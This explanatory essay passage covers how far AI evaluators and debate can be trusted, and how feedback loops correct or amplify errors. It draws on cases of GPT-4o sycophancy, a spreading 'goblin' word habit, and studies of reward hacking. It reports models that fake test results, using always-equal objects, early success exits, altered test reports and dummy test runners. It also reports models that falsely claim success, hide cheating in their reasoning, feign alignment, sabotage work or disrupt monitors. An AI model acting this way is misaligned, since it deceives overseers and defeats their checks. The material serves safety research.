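The developers can't measure *Z* directly. They have to estimate it by imagining how an agent might attack, and a more capable agent may need fewer steps than they expect. They could lower ε instead, but if a single action could do the damage, ε would have to be about one in a million to give a 99% chance of an error-free session. Showing that ε is that low would take about three million test cases without an error.

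Buhl and colleagues leave the definition of an "action" open, and its size also affects the count. If developers count each experiment, rather than each command, as one action, the agent takes far fewer actions, but one bad action may be enough to ruin a paper.

The calculation fails if errors come in clusters. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 99 sessions out of 100 and 1,000 errors in the other one. Its error rate is still 0.001, an average of ten errors a session. But the chance of at least fifty errors in a session is now 1%, and at two sessions a day this happens about every fifty days. Independent accidents wouldn't produce this pattern, but an agent that misbehaved only when it saw a certain kind of question could.

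Resets matter for a similar reason. If errors carry over from one session to the next, an agent that averages ten errors a session has about an even chance of reaching fifty after five sessions, or two and a half days. After seven sessions the chance is over 99%. Buhl and colleagues mention that an agent might interfere with the reset, and that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. Errors can also survive in a more ordinary way, because the reset wipes the data centre but not the papers that developers have already received. For example, an early paper might contain a false result that the developers build their next question on.

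As an extra safeguard for these papers, the developers in the sketch train a version of the model as a checker, hold several debates about each paper, and use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would have about a one in 3,000 chance of passing five. But if a sound paper had a 95% chance each time, the developers would still reject nearly a quarter of sound papers. Five debates are also hardly better than one if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge.

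### Errors that retraining leaves in place

Christiano's bound assumes that the training signal is right. Buhl and colleagues suggest a second bound for a signal that is sometimes wrong:

*O*(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*)

The first term covers mistakes the agent makes before training corrects them. The second covers mistakes that further training can't correct, because the judge doesn't detect them. These make up a fraction ε′ of all *T* decisions, and each can cause a loss of up to ρ.

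Suppose ρ is $1, *k* is 10 and ε′ is 0.001. Ignoring constants, the two terms are:

| Decisions (*T*) | Before training catches up (ρ*k*√*T*) | Left in place by the judge (ρε′*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 billion | $1 million | $10 million |

At first, nearly all of the possible loss comes from slow learning, so retraining ten times as often cuts the total by nearly 90%. After ten billion decisions, retraining that often cuts the total by only about 8%, because it doesn't reduce the losses in the second column, which only a better training signal can reduce.

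A loss that grows with every decision can be acceptable, since the benefits grow too. In this example the second term adds a tenth of a cent of loss per decision, so an agent that earns a cent each time is still well worth using. The bound is reassuring only if ρ limits the loss from each error and ε′ stays small.

### When an AI evaluator supplies the training signal

When an AI evaluator grades another model's training, the first term corresponds roughly to random errors and the second to systematic ones. Retraining on the evaluator's verdicts can't remove the systematic errors because those verdicts cause them.

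One grade in a million has almost no effect on the trained model, so each grade is a very low-stakes decision. But the choice of evaluator determines every grade, and a developer who chooses badly may not find out until after the model's release. Christiano's argument therefore supports delegating individual grades more than it supports trusting the evaluator.

ε′ also does not necessarily stay small under training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The correct answers were available but were used only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the trained model's solution, the rewards it gave kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the trained model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

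They then had the same model also act as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Slower training may explain some of the delay in cheating, since the runs with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic.

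The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, right or wrong. Limiting them to 150 words or fewer solved this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They could see the problem because they had an answer key, which the developers in the safety case wouldn't have.

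Even without deliberate cheating, the trained model may be wrong more often than its judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must infer the judge's standards from its verdicts and never see the true answers. In ordinary online learning, if someone mislabels 0.1% of cases, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 0.1%, but in debate it may stay higher. For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but where *m* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *m*. If *d* were 10 and the judge got 1,000 of a million debates wrong, the learner might make around 10,000 mistakes, an error rate of 1%.

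These problems were specially constructed, and real ones may be easier. But the result means that a developer can't measure the judge's error rate and use it as ε′. The study also describes problems that two competing debaters can never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters would solve them after a fixed number of mistakes. This makes the first claim of the safety case harder to support, because that claim requires training to reach the equilibrium.

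### How well judges follow a debate

Debate is meant to make judges more accurate, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements instead.

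AI judges started much more accurate than people and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels didn't significantly help AI judges, but a confidence-weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

A judge that is right 57.6% of the time on two-way choices can still train a model if its errors are random, since by the formula for *J* about 15% of the signal would remain. But the participants' errors came partly from shared false beliefs, and training would reinforce such errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined 196 written responses to debates in which one side used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. In 62% of the responses, the judge had sided with the biased debater.

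The safety case requires judges to answer only the small question at the end of a debate, which should be easier than following the whole debate. Buhl and colleagues still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. They suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. A follow-up from the same institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, again identifies systematic human error as a weak point and looks for changes to the debate rules that would partly compensate for it.

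### Better rules for debate

Researchers have made more progress on the second claim, that winning a debate requires being right. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater can avoid losing by using an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out the rules that the sketch had already relied on before they were published. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The proofs show that training to win under these rules leads to correct behaviour in most cases, but how to apply the rules to real language models remained an open question.

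*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with rules that make honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical method is justified because most published papers support it, and she lists two-thirds of them as doing so. If at most half really do, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Each time Bob picks a paper at random from her list, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the method. After 17 picks, the chance that he has found none is below 1%.

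Alice might claim only that 50 papers out of 99 support the method. Her conclusion then fails if even one of those papers does not, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. This also rules out such arguments when they are correct.

The study also proves that no rules can do fundamentally better if they treat the human judge as a black box that answers questions. Its guarantees assume the judge's answers are correct, so better rules of this kind reduce errors from the debate but not those from the judge.

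Evidence on sabotage itself is reassuring so far, though it has limits. UK AISI gave models research tasks without prompting them to misbehave and found no attempts at sabotage. Manual review showed that the few apparent cases were mistakes by the AI judge that read the results. Reviewing flagged cases can't reveal any sabotage the judge missed.

### When a few errors are enough

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the safety case stops working in high-stakes settings. The fourth claim fails by definition, since a few bad actions are enough to cause disaster in these settings. The third also fails, because an irreparable error can happen before any retraining. The developers would need to know in advance that the agent will behave well in situations it has never met, and that it hasn't been faking good behaviour during training.

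Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument. The first is to have the agent propose many actions and train it on debate's judgments of them before any takes effect, while mistakes are still harmless. They think this might make the third claim hold but only partly help with the fourth. In the earlier example, if an independent check caught 90% of bad proposals, the error rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. Over 10,000 actions, that still leaves one expected error and a 63% chance of at least one.

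The second idea is that methods for detecting exploration hacking might also find situations in which a model would behave badly, so that developers could train the model on those situations before using it. Buhl and colleagues also hope that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more serious, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. Claude Code's classifier did catch more of the clearly dangerous commands than of the ambiguous ones, but errors that are easy to recognise aren't necessarily severe. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in either idea, and they don't consider the basic safety case strong with current techniques, even when the stakes are low.

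Their best hope for the low-stakes version is that developers could use it for early, closely contained AI systems that help make later ones safe. A further difficulty is that people will act on the research these systems produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which AI agents produce most of the evidence about whether the next model is safe. It argues that the conclusion could be disastrously wrong even if no agent attempts sabotage. Some of the work has no clear standard of success, people judge it badly, and training on their approval favours the errors they are least likely to notice. Other fields correct such errors through later experiments, but here the later experiment may be the release of a dangerous model.

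The errors can also be linked. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten papers were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. Debating each paper separately wouldn't reveal this link, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

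The isolated data centre can keep ρ small for each action the agent takes inside it, but not for the decision to release the next model. That decision may rest on hundreds of those actions, and developers may be unable to reverse it. Before relying on the agent's research to make it, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the same agent, judge or assumptions.

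## Feedback that corrects errors and feedback that amplifies them

Independent evidence about a verdict matters less if later events will correct the verdict anyway. Defenders of an AI reviewer may argue that if it approves a bad change, something will break, an engineer will find the cause, and the damage will be small. They are often right, but the argument fails if any of these doesn't happen.

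### Five conditions for a tolerable error

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The error produces a signal that a person or a program could notice.
2. The signal doesn't depend on the evaluator that made the error.
3. The signal arrives before any serious harm.
4. Someone acts on it.
5. They can undo the harm the error has done so far.

If all five hold, people can safely tolerate the error. Each can fail while the others look secure.

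Some errors give no signal. Suppose the online shop's AI approves a change to the search page that ranks slightly worse products first. Nothing crashes, and customers don't complain, because they never see the products they would have preferred.

Other signals come from the evaluator itself. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment, presented at a 2026 conference, in which models answered questions and also reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report success whether or not they were right. For example, if a false report gained one point when nobody audited it and lost four when someone did, false reports would gain points on average whenever auditors checked fewer than 20% of them. Using a second AI as the auditor may not help much if the two share blind spots.

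A signal can also come too late. If an AI evaluator passes a fault in a car's brake software, the first sign of it may be a crash. Everyone would notice, and the manufacturer might recall the cars that day, but that wouldn't help the people in the crash.

Sometimes a good signal arrives in time and nobody acts on it. The shop's AI let through the bug that cut off addresses, and parcels started coming back while every record could still be repaired. But staff blamed customers for mistyping their addresses.

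The last premise matters even when no single error is serious. Suppose an AI sends one caller in 100 to the wrong department, and each of them loses ten minutes before someone corrects the mistake. That time can't be recovered, and at a million calls a month it adds up to about 1,700 hours a month. A company might reasonably accept this loss, but it should calculate the total before deciding.

Some errors come close to meeting all five conditions. When an approval classifier wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent learns of the block at once and often finds another way. But a general claim that errors will be found and fixed is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on all five conditions holding together. If each held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%.

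### A multiplier for each cycle

In AI development, feedback often comes in cycles. A model produces outputs, an evaluator judges them, and the developer trains the next version on the results. Write *g* for the factor by which one cycle multiplies an error, such as the share of outputs with a certain fault. Then

*error after n cycles* = *initial error* × *g*ⁿ

| Multiplier (*g*) | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
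|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% of its original size | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 759% | 5,767% |

Feedback corrects the error if *g* is below 1 and amplifies it if *g* is above 1. If training makes a fault *a* times as common in each cycle, and checks then remove a share *c* of it, *g* is *a*(1 − *c*). For example, if training doubles a fault, checks have to remove half of it to stop it growing and more than half to shrink it.

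Even when *g* is below 1, a faulty evaluator that stays in use keeps adding new errors. If it adds errors equal to 1% of outputs in each cycle and *g* is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2%. If *g* is 0.9, it settles at 10%. Old errors fade in both cases, but the error rate can't reach zero until someone fixes the evaluator.

A single system can also have a different *g* for each kind of error, and the total then gives a misleading picture. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 990 are of kinds that feedback halves in each cycle and ten are of a kind that grows by half:

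| Cycle | Errors that shrink | Errors that grow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 124 | 34 | 158 |
| 5 | 31 | 76 | 107 |
| 10 | 1 | 577 | 578 |

A developer who tracked only the total would see steady improvement for five cycles. By then, most of the remaining errors would be the kind that feedback makes worse.

The model is rough. Growth has to slow eventually because no fault can affect more than 100% of outputs, and *g* changes when people notice a fault and respond. The model is most useful early on, when a growing error is still too rare to attract attention.

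### How carmakers rate their software tools

Engineers who write software for cars use other programs to generate code and to test it. A fault in one of these tools could put a fault in the car. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an international standard usually known as ISO 26262, has a clause on how much confidence to place in such tools. Conrad, Sandmann and Munier explain in *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) that the clause applies when safety work relies on a tool and nobody fully checks its relevant outputs.

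ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's trade association, describes the procedure. An engineer asks whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car, or fail to detect one. If so, the engineer judges how likely the team is to prevent or catch the malfunction's effects. The answers give a "tool confidence level", where a higher number means that the tool needs more scrutiny:

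| Could a malfunction matter? | Confidence in preventing or catching it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

A tool at level 1 needs no further evidence. At levels 2 and 3, the team has to qualify the tool, for example by testing it or by examining how its maker developed it. The choice of method also depends on how dangerous a failure of the car part would be.

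The rating therefore depends on how a team uses a tool as well as on the tool itself. In one of ZVEI's examples, a program that turns a design into code is at level 3 if nobody tests the code systematically. It drops to level 1 if the team fully verifies the code, or if a second generator produces the code independently and the team compares the results. Another example, closer to an AI code reviewer, is a tool that searches code for a particular kind of error that the team's other tests don't focus on. This tool is at level 3 because an error it misses will probably stay in the product.

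In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues applied the procedure to 37 tools in a real automotive project. At first, 11 tools needed qualification. After the team added checks, mostly low-effort ones such as having someone read a log file, only one did. The team rated each error separately and gave each tool the rating of its least detectable error. They counted a later step as a check only if it received something the tool had produced or affected.

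By this standard, the online shop's reviewer would be at level 3. The shop's tests would probably catch a bug that crashes the checkout page, but they wouldn't catch the one that cuts off long addresses. The reviewer's average accuracy wouldn't change this rating.

The weak point is the judgement that later steps will catch an error, which engineers base on their knowledge of the process and can get wrong. Slotosch and colleagues warn that two supposedly independent tools can fail together if they share a component. The judgement can also become wrong when the process changes. ZVEI points out that removing a redundant tool may invalidate the argument for trusting the one that remains. A company that replaces its human testers with an AI may similarly need to reconsider how far it trusts its AI code reviewer, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

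### Do tolerated monopolies correct themselves?

The best-known claim that one type of error corrects itself comes from competition law. In "The Limits of Antitrust" (1984), the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook compared two mistakes a court can make: tolerating a practice that harms competition (a false acceptance) and condemning a harmless one (a false rejection).

Easterbrook argued that market forces correct false acceptances, since a monopolist's high prices attract rivals who take away its power. Market forces don't correct a mistaken prohibition, which becomes a precedent that makes other firms give up the useful practice too. He concluded that courts should worry more about condemning good practices than about tolerating bad ones. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, write that the US Supreme Court has embedded this idea deeply in the law.

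The claim is the opposite of what usually holds for an evaluator that approves an agent's actions, where a wrongly blocked action has to be retried but a wrongly approved one may destroy data. Neither type of error inherently corrects itself.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts that new rivals will limit a monopolist's power where they can enter the market easily. But he points out that Easterbrook's conclusion also depends on an assumption its supporters leave unstated, that rivals arrive often, quickly and strongly enough to make wrongly tolerating a monopolist the less harmful mistake. He finds little reason to believe this. Defenders of the claim cite General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox as dominant firms that eventually declined, but these firms generally stayed dominant for decades.

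Cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to limit competition, are also durable. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990. They lasted more than eight years on average, and enforcement ended 80% of them. If their chance of collapsing on their own was the same every year, these figures imply that they would have lasted about 40 years on average without enforcement. That is probably too high for cartels in general, since one that collapses quickly is less likely to be convicted. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with rapid self-correction.

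A monopolist can also attack the competition that is supposed to correct it. Microsoft kept its power in operating systems partly by excluding web browsers and a programming language that threatened it. The *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper, protected its monopoly by obstructing a rival that used radio, then a new technology. In such cases, the error weakens the feedback that should have removed it. Similarly, a code reviewer that wrongly approves a change disabling the shop's error reports makes its later mistakes harder to find.

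Easterbrook acknowledged that markets can take a long time to work, and wrote that the purpose of competition law was to speed them up. His claim that mistaken precedents outlast market power has some support. In 2007 the Supreme Court overturned a ban, in place since 1911, on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices. If that ban was a mistake, it lasted longer than most cartels. Baker nevertheless rejects Easterbrook's claim as a general rule.

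The disagreement is about speeds, and general principles can't settle it. That requires finding out how long each kind of error lasts and what ends it. Likewise, a developer who says that engineers will revert any bad change an AI approves should know what share of past bad changes engineers reverted, how long this took, and how much harm the changes did first.

### A flattering model, withdrawn within days

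In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and user feedback quickly corrected the mistake. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

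The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

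Before release, the company's automatic tests of the model generally showed good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial had much the same weakness as the new reward. Both treated users' approval as a sign of quality, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial.

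Experienced staff who talked to the model before release gave a more independent signal. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The fault then came to light within days:

| Date | Event |
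|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and OpenAI starts two days of monitoring. |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear. Late that night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |

Once the model was public, the error was clear and OpenAI acted on it. The company could undo the release because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the previous version, but it couldn't undo what people had done on the model's advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in a million of them to make a damaging decision, that would be 500 people. OpenAI gave no estimate of the actual harm.

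The staff's warning was the only one early enough to prevent all of it. OpenAI said it would give such impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. These changes make someone more likely to act on an early warning. The rapid rollback shows how well OpenAI could respond to a fault that millions of people could see, but that ability is little help with a fault that users enjoy or never notice.

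### How the goblins spread

OpenAI took much longer to correct its models' habit of mentioning goblins, even though people noticed it early. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%.

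The multiplier *g* was 2.75 for goblins and about 1.5 for gremlins over that one release. If *g* stayed at 2.75, goblins would be about 157 times as common after five releases. But they were still rare at the time, and OpenAI says their prevalence did not look especially alarming.

Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the first clue to the cause. Answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

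The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of this. To find the rest, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The comparison led them to the faulty reward.

The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but during training its habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI says a feedback loop could then keep the habit growing, because the more often a model mentioned goblins, the more often they appeared in the answers that the company reused as training examples.

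OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after GPT-5.4's launch, and mentions fell. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the discovery came too late for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and a wider search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

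This evidence fits a feedback loop, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without those examples to see how much they contributed. OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice. The instruction suppressed the mentions but didn't remove the model's tendency to make them.

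OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026, about five months after it first saw the pattern. Nobody was in danger, so the company had little reason to hurry. But the case is worrying because this fault was easy to see, and a less visible one could have spread in the same way. "Goblin" is a strange word to find in an answer about code, and a program can count it. If the reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, probably nobody would have asked for a check on it.

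### When rewarded cheating leads to other misbehaviour

The goblin habit stayed recognisable as it spread. Errors in a grader may also lead to a different kind of misbehaviour, which tests for the original fault would miss. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. "Reward hacking" means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

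The study gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing tests on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, in which the cheats worked. They included:

- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds
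- ending the program with a code that means "success" before the tests run
- changing a settings file so that the test report says "passed"

Each time a model cheated successfully, the grader accepted work it should have rejected. The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to the original tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that models that had learned to cheat became misaligned across all the tests. Some pretended to share their developer's aims, cooperated with malicious people or carried out sabotage.

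This may happen because the model draws a general lesson about itself. If training repeatedly rewards it for something it has learned to regard as bad, it may become more like a character who does bad things. Three measures helped in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, making the later safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A model that has permission to cheat isn't disobeying anyone, so it has less misbehaviour to generalise from.

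### Mixed replications

Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four models from two families, Olmo and GPT-OSS, and hard programming problems on which the three cheats worked.

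When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew about the cheats only from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The effect on other behaviour varied widely. These are results for some of the models that learned to cheat, on tests of whether a model would frame a colleague and whether it would disrupt a system that monitored it:

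| Model | Source of knowledge about cheating | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% |

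On other tests, such as general questions about the model's views, misaligned answers were much less common. The cheating may not explain all of the misbehaviour. For two of the four models, reading the documents raised the overall misalignment score before any cheating had earned a reward. Anthropic had not found this effect. A version of Olmo 7B trained without the chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

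Measuring the effect also depended on an AI judge that made mistakes. The original judge, designed for Claude, counted gibberish from smaller models as scheming and answers such as "I do not have goals" as signs of misalignment. Golechha and colleagues replaced this judge with a stricter one and dropped two of the original six tests from their main results. Without that correction, they would have reported more misalignment than there was.

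They also found that one training setting affected whether the cheating was visible. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. With a higher penalty, models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A developer who relied on that reasoning to detect faulty grading would then have lost that evidence. This result comes from only a few runs.

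In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov found that wider misbehaviour was even more limited. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of coding tasks. They didn't tell the models about any cheats, but both discovered some. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models cheated more on some new tasks, mostly ones similar to those in training.

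But the models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment, except the monitoring test, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause wider misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was evil while still rewarding it for cheating. The model went on cheating and showed no other change.

Both models became misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models had learned a collection of tricks instead of a general character. Anthropic's invented documents may have taught its models to see cheating as a single trait that goes with malice. The new training may also have been too short or too limited to software for a wider effect to appear.

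The evidence that cheating itself spreads is firmer. IBM Research reports that models that had learned one exploit could often use others or discover them faster, and that training a "student" model on a cheating model's outputs made it cheat more. The cheating also tended to appear alongside real performance gains, which makes it easier to miss. So a developer whose grader accepts faked test results should expect cheating on similar tasks and perhaps in later models. Whether worse behaviour follows seems to depend on the model and its training in ways that nobody can yet predict.

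The evidence on preventing that worse behaviour is also mixed. When Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on Olmo 7B, the benefit was unclear. The versions given permission to cheat learned to cheat fastest and misbehaved most often on the tests about colleagues and monitors. Even if inoculation does stop cheating from leading to worse behaviour, the model still fakes its test results, and only better grading will fix that.
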